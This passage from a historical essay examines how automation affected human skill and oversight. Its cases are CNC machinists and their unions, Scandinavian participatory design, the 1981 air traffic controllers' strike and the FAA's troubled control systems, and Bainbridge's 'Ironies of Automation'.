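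The Task Force's proposal on copilots' licences would have raised the standard for what was now a new pilot's first cockpit job, but it would not have replaced the months or years new pilots had once spent watching experienced crews from the third seat.

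## Plant surveys and union-designed machines, 1970–1991

When the machinists at Lynn fought General Electric over numerical control, the programs for their machines came from an office on punched tape. In the mid-1970s manufacturers began putting small computers into the machines' control units, which was called computer numerical control (CNC). Operators could now edit or even write programs at the machine, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984). Some parts were still too complex to program beside a running machine. For the rest, managers could choose who wrote the programs, so researchers could compare plants with similar machines whose managers had chosen differently.

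### Did machinists lose their skills?

*Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) used government wage surveys of American machinery makers to follow 57 machining jobs over 30 years as numerical control spread. Average skill fell by about 1% on one measure and did not change significantly on others. Keefe concluded that the figures supported neither Braverman's followers, who expected the machines to reduce skill, nor the writers who expected them to raise it.

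Average skill can stay the same while the people running most of the machines become less skilled. Suppose ten machinists each have a skill score of 6. After the shop automates, eight operators score 5 and two workers who set up the machines score 10. The average is still 6, but less skilled people now run most of the machines, and the shop's ability to correct a bad cut depends on how quickly one of the two setters can reach the machine. Wage surveys also can't show how well anyone copes with a faulty program.

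In *Automation and skill*, Adler (1987) read the latest research from several countries as evidence that automation raises skill, but he also wanted to broaden the definition of skill to include responsibility. Under that definition, an operator's skill can rise because a mistake now has more serious consequences, even if he knows less about cutting metal. Overseeing a machine requires that knowledge as well as responsibility.

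Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, studied what happened to jobs as machine tools were computerised. To measure an industry's exposure to CNC independently of its own decision to buy it, they combined the mix of machine tools the industry owned in 1958 with the rate at which each type became computerised in the exports of the leading foreign makers. For example, if half of all exported lathes and a tenth of exported presses had computer control, an industry whose tools were 60% lathes and 40% presses by value would have an exposure of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. An industry with the opposite mix would have an exposure of 26%.

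Between 1970 and 2010, the more exposed industries raised their output per worker and cut production jobs. Their demand shifted from workers with only a high-school education to those with degrees. The job losses were mainly among non-union workers. Boustan and colleagues offer two possible reasons, with different consequences for oversight. Unionised firms may have bought the machines more slowly, in which case their machinists kept their skill by continuing to cut metal by hand. Or the firms may have bought the machines and reduced their workforces gradually. Experienced machinists would then have stayed beside the new machines for some years, as the older firemen stayed on diesel locomotives, and the firms would have lost their knowledge later.

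They also cite Keefe as evidence that machine shops replaced skilled machinists with unskilled machine tenders. That is hard to reconcile with Keefe's own summary, unless the shift was small or gains in other jobs offset it. Other research they cite found that plants with CNC required more of newly hired operators. The national figures are therefore not good evidence that machinists in general lost their skills, but large losses could still have occurred in particular shops.

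### Who wrote the programs

In 1986 and 1987, Maryellen Kelley surveyed production managers at a random sample of American plants in 21 industries to find out which employers let blue-collar workers program machines. She reported the results in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990). She used a regression to separate the influence of the technology, the product, the plant's promotion system, its labour relations and the size of the organisation. Technology and product markets alone did not determine who programmed. Workers had the most opportunity to program in small plants owned by small firms, even after she controlled for the plants' machines and products.

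This partly supports Kuttner's argument that machinists in small job shops planned their own cuts, but not his estimate of the share of machines in those shops. Managers may also have described the official division of work and missed what operators did on the night shift, when no programmer was in the building.

The Office of Technology Assessment's researchers found a less encouraging picture in 1983, when they spent up to a day at each of seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut. The shops had 10 to 200 employees and no unions. Operators rarely wrote their own programs. Several owners had bought numerical control partly to manage with less skilled workers, and one said he had spent half his life begging machinists to stay. The researchers had chosen shops with unusually many numerically controlled machines for their size, so these owners may have been keener than most to centralise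 the work. Kelley's much larger random sample is the better guide to small firms in general. However, her finding that small shops let operators program more often than large ones did is consistent with many small shops refusing to allow it.

In an earlier, 1986 review of case studies from several countries, Kelley had found no general pattern of deskilling or upgrading. She listed labour relations, how a plant had organised work before the machines came, and unexpected trouble with the technology among the reasons for the differences. Such trouble matters because a manager who plans to have someone only push buttons may change his mind after the machine has ruined enough parts. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley (1989) reported that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of the machines in many of the American plants she studied.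 Sharing control can help oversight if the programmer handles the geometry and the operator can correct what goes wrong in the cut, but it helps less if each has to wait for the other's permission.

British researchers got similar results from studies inside factories. Bryn Jones, who studied numerical control in British engineering plants, argued in 1982 that nothing in the equipment itself forced managers to take skill from operators. He thought the outcome depended on factors such as a firm's products, the supply of skilled labour and the position of its unions. Wilkinson (1981) followed several British firms as they brought microelectronics into batch production in *Technical change and work organisation*, and published a book based on the research in 1983. He objected to treating machines as having an "impact" on skill. In his cases, managers, engineers and workers each tried to build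 their own interests into the equipment and the jobs around it, and the division of work resulted from that bargaining.

In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and colleagues made a closer comparison between British and West German factories that used CNC. The German firms were more willing to treat programming as part of a skilled machinist's trade, while British firms more often gave it to a planning department. Apprenticeship helps explain this, because German operators and foremen usually had the same basic training. Countries differ in too many ways for such a comparison to isolate one cause, but it shows that factories could adopt the same kind of machine and either keep the skill to correct a program on the shop floor or remove it. The German practice evidently didn't deter firms from adopting the technology. According to 1987 figures quoted in the National Academies' *People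 and Technology in the Workplace* (1991), 49% of machine tools in Germany were numerically controlled, compared with 40% in the United States.

### Watching the cut

The Office of Technology Assessment also sent researchers to three large unionised companies, which made tractors, aircraft and cars. At the aircraft company, programmers now made many of the decisions about a cut, but the operator still controlled speeds and feeds. He needed skill to supervise the machine, but had little chance to use that skill during long cuts. Some parts ran for hours, and a few for days, before he had to set up another. One operator found it hard to keep checking the measurements because he had come to rely on the tape, even though he knew it could be wrong.

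Operators who could do some programming were the only skilled machinists at the sites who felt positive about the new machines. Machinists with only two or three years' experience complained less of boredom, perhaps because they had never planned a whole job by hand. This is awkward for employers, because the workers best able to recognise a bad cut were the most likely to dislike the job.

In the tractor company's flexible manufacturing system, a computer coordinated several machine tools and moved parts between them. Its operators were less bored because more things went wrong, and they alternated between quiet spells and severe pressure. The designers had tried to remove the need for operators to intervene, but the project manager admitted that the system depended on their intervention.

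Workers at the large companies often complained about training. Machinists at the aircraft plant could take courses after hours, but the classes did not cover what their own machines could do. One machinist compared this to putting the pilot of a DC-3 in a 747 and telling him to ask the man in the right-hand seat.

Above the same shop floor, a panel showed supervisors whether each of 66 machines was running, stopped, or running at less than 80%. Managers could spot a slowdown that went any further than the one at TRW, but they could not tell from the panel whether an operator was protecting a worn cutter or taking it easy. The company had agreed with the union not to use the system's information to discipline anyone, which gave operators some protection if they slowed a cut for a good reason. Operators said individual supervisors still had informal ways of punishing people.

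The visits were short, and managers or unions picked most of the people the researchers interviewed. The cases are good evidence of what could happen in an advanced plant but not of how often it did.

### Did union rules keep members from programming?

American unions had reason to defend narrow job classifications, which kept more workers on the payroll and protected senior ones from displacement, as a National Academies panel explained in *Technological Change and the Work Environment* (1987). Managers had liked them too, because they could train replacements cheaply and leave decisions to supervisors. But such job-control rules could easily get in the way when a CNC machine made it sensible for one person to plan, cut and repair. If a contract defined a machinist's job as running the machine, a manager or another union could say that programming belonged to somebody else.

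Unions also used these rules to claim programming, as the General Motors toolmakers had done in 1961. At the car plant that the Office of Technology Assessment visited, union members instead gained programming work as the company loosened the rules. It was combining job classifications, and its welder repairmen now programmed the robots and did electrical, hydraulic and robotic work that had once belonged to separate trades. Production workers in the same shop, however, lost control over the pace of their own jobs.

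The Connecticut shops had no union contracts, yet their owners still kept most operators away from programming. Employers who wanted central control could therefore get it without job-control rules.

Kelley and Harvey Brooks gathered broader evidence by surveying metalworking plants. Half the plants had employee involvement committees, in which workers and managers solved problems together. According to The American Prospect's *New Industrial Culture Journeys Toward Collaboration* (1991), in plants with both the latest computerised machines and a committee, workers were likely to gain programming work only if there was also a union. Non-union plants with committees tended to be less efficient than those without.

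The explanation in The American Prospect is that workers keep useful knowledge to themselves unless someone independent of management can protect them. A machinist who shows his employer how to fix every program may be helping to abolish his own job, but with a union he can bargain over what happens next. This is plausible and would help explain why operators at Lynn cooperated once GE recognised and paid for the work. But managers may have set up committees for different reasons in union and non-union plants. A plant with a stable workforce and many skilled machinists could have been more likely both to have a union and to let them program the machines.

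The finding doesn't conflict with Kelley's result about small firms, because it applies to plants that had committees. A machinist in a ten-person shop might program because there was nobody else to do it, while one in a large plant with a programming office was more likely to need an organisation's support. The finding also doesn't isolate the effect of job-control rules, since a union brings shop stewards, seniority and the threat of a strike as well. On this evidence, the rules could keep machinists from programming in a particular plant, but having a union generally did not.

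Unions that asked for a larger part in production did not always get it. At the American Bosch plant in Springfield, Massachusetts, which made fuel-injection equipment, members of Local 206 wanted to keep the say in production they had gained during the Second World War. Their newsletter urged them to make suggestions and improve the product. Forrant (1996), in *Quality and selling price go hand in hand, like ham and eggs*, traces these efforts from 1950 to 1970, through several changes of union leadership. The members offered their knowledge partly to protect their jobs, but the financial holding company that had bought the plant in 1948 cut costs by moving work to lower-wage plants in the South and to joint ventures in Europe.

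By the early 1980s the International Association of Machinists was giving its locals a model list of demands called the Workers' Technology Bill of Rights. It included the right to take part in every decision that led to new technology and to monitor control rooms. In one California negotiation, the employer ignored even the request to retrain displaced workers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

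### Norway's data agreements

Norwegian metalworkers had started earlier and got further. In 1971 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center who had helped invent the programming language Simula. The researchers first planned to study companies' computer systems and report to the union. They soon decided that a report would change little and that they should produce whatever the local union clubs could use. Club members studied the planning and control systems in their own factories, wrote down what they wanted from them, and helped produce teaching material for other workers.

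The project's main product was a new kind of contract, the data agreement, which gave workers rights over computer systems their employer wanted to introduce. The project did not build any machines. The first agreements were local, and in 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general one. Workers could elect data stewards, who were shop stewards specialising in computer systems, with access to information about them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that Norwegian technology agreements covered information, training, participation and bargaining. Workers were entitled to general education about how computer systems were designed, as well as training for their own jobs.

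Norway's parliament put some of this into law. The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave workers advance notice of technical changes, access to company data banks and a part in decisions about the form and content of their jobs. Employers also had to try to avoid repetitive and machine-paced work. Sweden passed a law that year requiring employers to negotiate with the union before major changes.

These agreements mattered for oversight mainly because of their timing. The Norwegian rules let workers ask for a stop button or a better display before the company bought a control system. Workers who learn about a system after the purchase can still ask, but the supplier has already decided what the operator will see. The rules did not guarantee that anyone on the shop floor would have the time or knowledge to use this right.

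In at least one respect, the practice went beyond anything the operators at Lynn had won. Noble described Norwegian machinists who all trained as programmers, and programmers who learned to work with the operators so that they could adjust the programs. At Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker, operators edited programs at the machine, and the company kept the corrected version for the next batch once a programmer had approved it. Norway's laws and strong unions helped produce this arrangement, but Kongsberg also had practical reasons to want the corrections, because it made small batches of complicated parts. The data agreements outlasted the project, and other Scandinavian unions copied the approach.

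### Newspaper workers design their own system

Agreements let a union object to a system, but the union still had to choose from what suppliers offered. The UTOPIA project (1981–1985) tried to design an alternative. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with computer scientists and social scientists in Sweden and Denmark on tools for newspaper page make-up, the job of arranging text and pictures on a page. The Nordic printers wanted equipment that would still need a printer, whereas New York's Local No. 6 had tried to make new equipment too expensive.

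Most of the printers had never used a computer with a graphic screen, and a written specification meant little to them, so the designers built mock-ups from cardboard, plywood and slides. A printer would lay out a page on a pretend screen while somebody changed the picture by hand. He would stop when a step didn't match the way he worked. An empty box stood in for a laser printer. Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, described in his 1988 thesis how this let printers criticise a design before anybody had written the software. The mock-ups also brought out knowledge the printers found hard to put into words, such as how they judged whether a page was balanced.

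The project gave its requirements to Liber, a Swedish state-owned company that was developing a text and image system called TIPS. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested part of it. Journalists belonged to another union, which had little part in the design, and the new equipment revived the old question of who should do page make-up. TIPS was not a commercial success. Cheaper desktop publishing later let journalists and editors make up pages themselves, so most of the printers' jobs disappeared.

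UTOPIA's working methods far outlasted its product. Software designers adopted its mock-ups and early user trials, and the approach became known as participatory design. The union's original aim was to give users a say over jobs, but employers could use these methods without doing so. The project preserved little of the printers' working skill. It did show that skilled workers can say what they need to see and control if designers ask them in a form they can use.

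### Lathes that operators could program

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, thought that engineers designed badly when they gave the machine every task it could do and left people the rest. In a 1982 article quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, he argued that human skill could survive "by evolving into new skills in relation to new machines". Mike Cooley had reached a similar view as a designer and union leader at Lucas Aerospace. Workers there drew up a plan in the 1970s to replace some of the company's military work with socially useful products. Lucas rejected the plan and later dismissed Cooley.

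Rosenbrock's group worked on a computer-controlled lathe that a machinist could program himself, and then on a system of several machines. The machinist would work out the cuts while making the first parts of a batch, and software would help with the calculations and store the result. This resembled record-playback, except that the machinist could edit the recording afterwards and did not have to make every movement by hand.

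Some experts told the Office of Technology Assessment that the scheme was cosmetic because, unless the parts changed often, an operator who had made the first ones would then be watching an automatic machine like anyone else. This objection matters more for larger batches. Typical batches in the Connecticut shops ranged from 50 parts to several hundred. If each part takes 12 minutes, a batch of 50 runs for 10 hours and a batch of 500 for 100 hours. At that rate, an operator would have planned a new cut about every other day in some shops and might have waited more than two weeks in others.

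The critics were right about boredom but less right about oversight, because an operator who has chosen the speeds and the order of the cuts knows the reasons for them. When the two-hundredth part starts to chatter, he has a better idea of what he can safely change than someone who received the program from an office.

The lathe remained a research machine. From 1986 to 1989, British, Danish and German partners, including Cooley, developed the idea further in a European Community project on human-centred manufacturing. The project produced prototypes and trial installations, but no system that factories bought in large numbers.

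West German projects came closer to ordinary production. Since 1974 the government had paid for research on the "humanisation of work", with at least formal support from unions and employers, and companies had to negotiate major changes with elected works councils. In the 1980s researchers and manufacturers there developed workshop-oriented programming. The machinist built up the shape of a part on a screen, chose the tools and watched a simulated cut before starting the real one, so he could find some mistakes without spoiling any metal. German researchers also proposed staffing a flexible manufacturing system entirely with skilled workers who would rotate through nearly all the jobs, but as of 1983 they had not yet shown that this arrangement would last.

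Commercial suppliers were also moving toward machines that operators could program, for their own reasons. In 1981 the Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki Mazak began selling a control that worked out much of the program from dimensions and materials the operator entered in ordinary terms. Boustan and colleagues explain that Japanese makers had developed cheap computerised lathes mainly for small and medium-sized firms in their home market. A firm without a programming office needs a machine that its machinist can program. The same need would explain Kelley's finding about small American plants.

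Operator programming therefore survived as a standard feature of many CNC controls, though unions and sympathetic engineers deserve only part of the credit. Buyers could still lock the feature. Some American defence work also used programs that the Department of Defense had certified, which machinists could not freely change even if their employers trusted them.

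## Air traffic controllers, the 1981 strike and the new control systems

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. In the United States most of them work for the FAA. Tower controllers direct aircraft on and around an airport's runways. Terminal controllers use radar screens to handle climbs and descents within about 50 miles of an airport. Controllers at about twenty en-route centres direct aircraft cruising between airports. Each en-route controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector, and tells pilots by radio when to turn, climb or slow down.

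Air traffic controllers often have little time to act. Suppose two jets are 40 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The controller has just over two minutes to turn one of them before they come within five nautical miles of each other, the usual minimum separation at cruising height.

By 1981 computers helped controllers but did not make their decisions. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, a memoir of his years as an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, Gary Nelson (2024) describes the en-route system that the FAA had used since 1973. It turned radar signals into digital symbols and labelled each one with the flight's identity. Controllers still tracked flights on paper strips. If the radar computer failed, they could lay the display flat and push plastic markers called "shrimp boats" across it, using the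 strips to identify each blip. Older controllers already knew how to take over because they had worked this way before the computers arrived.

### The PATCO strike

The three main demands of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) did not concern automation. According to *The Pressures of PATCO* (Pels, 1995), the union wanted a $10,000 raise for everyone, a 32-hour week instead of 40 hours, and better pensions. The press and Congress concentrated on the raise, while Pels puts more weight on the stress of the job. The strike matters here because it removed most of the people who could do the job just as the FAA was planning computers that would do more of it.

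The controllers walked out on 3 August 1981, although federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 and barred them from working for the FAA, a ban that lasted until 1993. Their union, PATCO, lost its right to represent controllers that October.

The FAA had prepared for a walkout. Supervisors and military controllers worked alongside the controllers who had stayed, according to a retrospective on the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026). The agency also cut traffic. About 11,400 of 17,272 controllers had left, and the system could handle 75% to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) summary of its first investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. The Board, which investigates accidents, concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure to keep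 the system going. With fewer flights, the remaining controllers had a reasonable chance of giving each one enough attention.

### Full traffic with fewer qualified controllers

After the 1981 strike, air traffic recovered much faster than the skill of the controller workforce. In *Aviation Safety* (1986), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the workforce before the strike with the one four years later.

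| FAA air traffic staff | July 1981 | September 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully qualified controllers | 13,205 | 8,315 |
| Controllers in training | 3,039 | 4,217 |
| Assistants who did not control traffic | 0 | 1,466 |

Only about 3,400 fully qualified controllers remained immediately after the strike. By 1985 the FAA had reached its target of about 12,500 controllers, but a third of them were still in training. The agency reported its progress to Congress by counting "operational controllers", a category that included trainees certified on as few as two positions. In April 1985 it said the en-route centres had 82% of the operational controllers they needed. Five months later, only 53% of the centres' controllers were fully qualified.

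At the 74 large facilities that GAO studied, traffic was more than 7% higher in the first half of 1985 than in the first half of 1981, while the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen by 43%. Traffic per fully qualified controller therefore rose by nearly 90%. Trainees also handled aircraft, and when they are counted the increase was about 40%. Overtime across the system rose from 377,000 hours in 1980 to 908,000 in 1985.

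Before the strike, a controller took four or five years to qualify fully. Afterwards, the government waived some of the required time, which cut the training period roughly in half, but many recruits failed. At the FAA Academy, 42% of entrants did not graduate, and 35% of the graduates sent to the centres did not qualify there. At those rates, only about 38 of every 100 recruits bound for a centre would qualify. The rest took up the time of instructors who were short of experience. One controller told GAO that he had been fully qualified for eight months, was already training his second student, and had "no business" doing it.

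Controllers and supervisors rated on-the-job training worst for emergencies, backup systems, holding patterns and bad weather. These are the situations in which routine and the computer help a controller least. Facility managers thought the training was adequate or better. A 1989 GAO follow-up, also called *Aviation Safety*, found that most controllers still considered training in these subjects inadequate.

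The government could have recovered some skill by rehiring dismissed strikers, as members of Congress proposed. In a 1986 GAO survey, more than 60% of the workforce at the time and 85% of managers at the largest facilities opposed the idea.

### Accidents and unreported errors

Controllers did not cause a run of crashes in the years after the strike. One statistical study, *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, compared errors reported before and after August 1981, adjusted for traffic, and found a lower rate after the strike.

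That result depends on controllers having reported their errors as consistently as before, and the NTSB gave good reason to doubt that they did. For *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, its investigators interviewed about 350 people at 51 facilities and compared stored radar tracks and voice recordings with the official error reports. They found several unreported cases of aircraft coming too close, and controllers said that a considerable share of errors went unreported. Errors had also gone unreported before the strike, so the investigation does not show that the true error rate rose, but it does make the falling rate poor evidence of improvement.

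Staff shortages had also weakened the checks on controllers. The system relied on controllers to report themselves or their colleagues, which usually led to disciplinary action. Supervisors might have noticed more, but they were handling traffic almost full-time. Only 46% of the terminal facilities with suitable computers were recording radar data, because many of the specialists who set up the equipment were also working as controllers. The NTSB wanted the computers to detect violations automatically, and suggested protecting controllers who reported mistakes from punishment.

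By then the system was handling about as much traffic as before with about half the earlier workforce. The NTSB accepted that the system had operated safely, based on its accident record, but thought the margin of safety was too small. In January 1982 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, found the system as safe as before the strike. When GAO asked the foundation to look again for the 1986 audit, it concluded that this was no longer true.

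The closer people were to the work, the heavier they judged the workload to be. In GAO's survey, 70% of radar controllers thought they had to handle too much traffic at busy times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38% of the controllers under them, and facility managers thought it was true of 4%. Controllers had an interest in lighter work and managers had an interest in showing that they coped, so neither group's answers are a neutral measure. Even by the supervisors' estimate, more than 2,000 controllers were overloaded. GAO recommended limiting traffic again until staffing recovered.

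### The Advanced Automation System

In January 1982 the FAA published a plan to modernise air traffic control over the next two decades. According to GAO's *Examination of the Federal Aviation Administration's Plan for the National Airspace System* (1982), its aims included having fewer facilities and relying more on automation to raise productivity. The most ambitious element was Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA. In its third phase, computers would have found and resolved conflicts between aircraft, leaving controllers mainly to supervise.

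*Back To The Future*, Domogala's article for the international federation of controllers' associations, presents this phase as an attempt to replace the troublesome people who had just gone on strike. The timing fits, and the FAA did expect to save labour. But engineers had begun work on AERA before the strike, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that forecasts of growing traffic had driven the plan's schedule. The strike probably made automation more attractive to the FAA, but the idea did not start there.

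The same office consulted some 60 outsiders for its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982) and held a conference chaired by John McLucas, who had led the 1981 Task Force on cockpit crews. Some of the experts doubted that people could take an effective part in such a highly automated system, or step in when it failed. The FAA also promised large savings in the plan without publishing the analysis behind them.

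Nelson later worked on that cost-benefit analysis and found that the new system's benefits exceeded its costs, but in the passages that Domogala quotes, he says it would not have saved the government real money. The plan would have merged about 180 terminal facilities into some 23 automated centres. Much of the expected saving depended on not needing people for emergencies, but the FAA would have had to keep several large terminal facilities staffed as backups. Pay also rose with a facility's traffic, so each controller who remained in the merged centres would have cost more.

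The equipment for this was the Advanced Automation System, which was to replace the computers and workstations in centres, terminals and towers. IBM won the production contract in 1988. *Advance Automation System* (1998), a report by the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, examines what went wrong. The FAA required key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM tried to achieve this with very complicated software, while the FAA kept changing its requirements. By 1994 the engineers on the main en-route segment had rewritten every line of code once on average.

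According to Li, in *Advanced Automation System Problems Need To Be Addressed*, the programme's estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion in 1983 to as much as $7 billion by early 1994, with some parts eight years late. The FAA broke up the programme that June, after spending $2.6 billion, about $1.5 billion of it on work it could not use. For the smaller projects that followed, it raised the permitted failure time from three seconds a year to five minutes.

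Work on AERA continued in a more modest form, as software that warned controllers of possible conflicts and left the decision to them. A National Academies panel argued in 1998 that decisions should stay with controllers, and that designers should make sure controllers could intervene, or even take over manually, when automation failed. By then the delay had also left the FAA dependent on old computers that only a few remaining technicians understood, and the NTSB (1996) had urged the agency to find ways of keeping them. GAO had reported a critical shortage of technicians as early as 1987, which arose because the FAA had given priority to hiring controllers.

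### What controllers disliked about STARS

The FAA revived the terminal part of the cancelled programme as the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, or STARS. In September 1996 it hired Raytheon to install STARS at 172 facilities for $940 million, beginning in 1998. The plan was to save time by adapting a system already in use abroad.

Controllers now had a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and one of its members had led the group that wrote the requirements for STARS. The union wanted new equipment. In Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997), controllers familiar with STARS called replacements desperately needed but warned that this design might hinder their work. Their objections, which the Inspector General set out for Congress in *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), were specific:

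- Menus and lists opened in opaque windows, which could hide an aircraft.
- On the old console, a controller could turn a knob to change the brightness while still watching the traffic. STARS took four keystrokes and a trackball.
- The old screen drew a tail behind each aircraft, which helped controllers see where it was turning. STARS drew widely spaced dots.
- The desk had room for a notepad only if the controller pushed the keyboard into an awkward position. This met the contract, which specified space for the pad but not that the keyboard had to remain usable.

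Maintenance technicians also complained about the alarms. The main system signalled faults with colours and flashing images, while the backup used only colours, so a technician who had to switch between them in a crisis could misread an alarm.

The FAA learned all this late because of how it had planned the project. The agency acknowledged in a February 1995 planning document that the schedule left no time to design the system around its users. It had squeezed an estimated 32 months of software work and testing into 25. After it awarded the contract, it did not have controllers from a range of facilities try the system until the autumn of 1997, when development was nearly complete. In the Scandinavian printers' project, workers had been brought in at the mock-up stage.

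That December, twelve controllers tested a prototype with simulated Boston traffic. Raytheon had already restored the old style of keyboard. The STARS Human Factors Team's *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System Human Factors Review* (1997) lists 98 problems found over two days. Controllers became so absorbed in one menu window that they missed aircraft that colleagues were passing to them. The cursor sometimes jumped elsewhere on the screen, and the same keys did different things depending on where it was. A controller who tried to call up information on an aircraft could instead change the length of the lines joining labels to aircraft, with no message to explain what had happened. When the system switched to its emergency mode, it changed the range and brightness of the display just when the controller most needed a familiar picture.

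The controllers in the test had only about seven hours' experience with STARS, so unfamiliarity explains some of the trouble. The organisers had deliberately chosen people who already knew the issues, and nobody ran the old system alongside STARS for comparison. The test showed that the design could distract a controller from traffic, but not how often it would have done so after proper training.

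### The redesign and its price

Raytheon's original software tied the display closely to the calculation of aircraft positions, so even small screen changes were difficult. The FAA had the company separate the two and introduced the new system in stages. In May 2000, after two years of talks with Raytheon and the unions, the agency said it would spend $270 million to address the complaints, according to Nextgov's *FAA agrees to $270M fix* (2000). The date for the first full site slipped from 1998 to 2002. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002) puts the cost of temporary equipment during the delay at $90.5 million.

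The controllers' objections explain only part of the overrun. Raytheon had missed a software deadline in September 1997, before the twelve controllers tried the prototype, and tests after 1999 found more faults. The Inspector General's *Terminal Modernization* (2004) reported that by April 2004 the FAA had committed to only 50 sites, at a cost of $1.46 billion. That is about $29 million a site, compared with $5.5 million in the original plan, though the later figure spreads development costs over far fewer sites. Meanwhile, the FAA had installed a cheaper system, Common ARTS, at 141 facilities for about $239 million, and it worked well.

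A parallel project suggests that earlier consultation would have helped. In 1996, the FAA signed agreements with the controllers' union that required a scientific study of the design of the new en-route displays and set up a working group to settle disputes. It finished installing the displays in 2000. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of consultation, because the en-route project built on years of work from the Advanced Automation System, while STARS started from a foreign product.

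The redesign dealt with obstacles to seeing and directing traffic, so STARS was very probably easier to supervise than the version Raytheon first delivered. It is less certain whether it was easier to supervise than the old consoles. The 1997 team had recommended measuring controllers' performance in realistic simulations, but the later audits dealt mainly with cost, schedules and software faults. Some of those faults directly affected oversight. In 2004 the tracking software could lose an aircraft's identifying label or misjudge its height as it climbed or descended, and a better screen could not correct those errors.

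### How much of today's shortage began in 1981?

In 2025 the FAA had about 10,800 fully qualified controllers, roughly 3,000 fewer than it wanted and about 2,400 fewer than in July 1981. The FAA already believed in 1981 that it had more controllers than it needed, so the drop since then is doubtful evidence that the strike caused the 2025 shortage.

The ages of the replacements are a better test. Controllers generally have to start before they turn 31 and stop handling traffic at 56, and many can retire after 25 years. Someone hired at 25 in 1983 could retire in 2008 and had to leave by 2014. The strike was largely responsible for a wave of retirements, because the FAA hired thousands of young people within a few years of it and they became eligible to retire at around the same time. But even a recruit who was 20 in 1985 would have reached 56 in 2021, so by 2026 almost nobody from the rebuilding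 years was still controlling traffic.

The FAA could foresee these retirements decades ahead, and later decisions explain more of the present shortage. Budget cuts in 2013 stopped hiring and closed the Academy for months, and the pandemic interrupted training again in 2020. A National Academies committee reported in 2025 that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its own staffing models. The committee also found that the agency had too many controllers at some facilities and too few at others, an imbalance that the events of 1981 cannot explain.

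One staffing practice from the strike years may have outlasted the people who worked then. GAO (1987) found that the FAA had stopped staffing facilities for their busiest hours and had begun to provide only the minimum. A facility staffed that way has few people to spare for training, and interruptions in hiring affect it more. It is hard to say how much this still matters, because the FAA has revised its staffing standards several times since.

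The government's latest plans no longer treat automation as a substitute for hiring. In 2025 the FAA said it would recruit at least 8,900 controllers by 2028. The Department of Transportation said it would replace ageing radars, communications and software, including STARS, over the same period, and Congress provided an initial $12.5 billion. New software could reduce the work in each sector, but experienced controllers will have to test and learn it while also handling traffic and training the recruits.

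## How operators lose the ability to take over, 1983–2015

When a radar computer failed in the 1970s, older air traffic controllers could carry on because they had once done the job without it, but later recruits had no such experience. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation creates this problem wherever people stay on as a backup. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with continuous-process plants, such as refineries and power stations.

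In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These are often an odd collection, and they usually include the hardest task, taking over when the process goes wrong.

An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a vessel smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots the other way. Physical skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched an automatic plant for years may have become a beginner again. When he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the temperature to swing. He also needs more skill than the job used to require, because he takes over only when the process is already behaving strangely.

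Operators of automated plants also lose knowledge, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but someone who has to take over from a computer at once doesn't have that time.

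Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can watch for faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Employers may make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

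Later experiments suggest that people miss more of an automatic system's faults when they have other tasks to do. In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues reported on 40 people who flew a simple computer simulation in half-hour sessions while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. People who also had to steer and manage fuel caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the gauges did very well, although faults were far more common in the simulation than in a real plant.

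Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She connected this with the value people place on skill, since a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. Whatever their motives, the operators were getting practice that the automatic system had taken away. She was less sympathetic to operators who demanded high pay after their job had shrunk to monitoring, and thought the work no longer justified their status. Her own argument supports them more than she allowed, because an employer who relies on them in an emergency needs them to be unusually skilled.

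### Eleven years between failures

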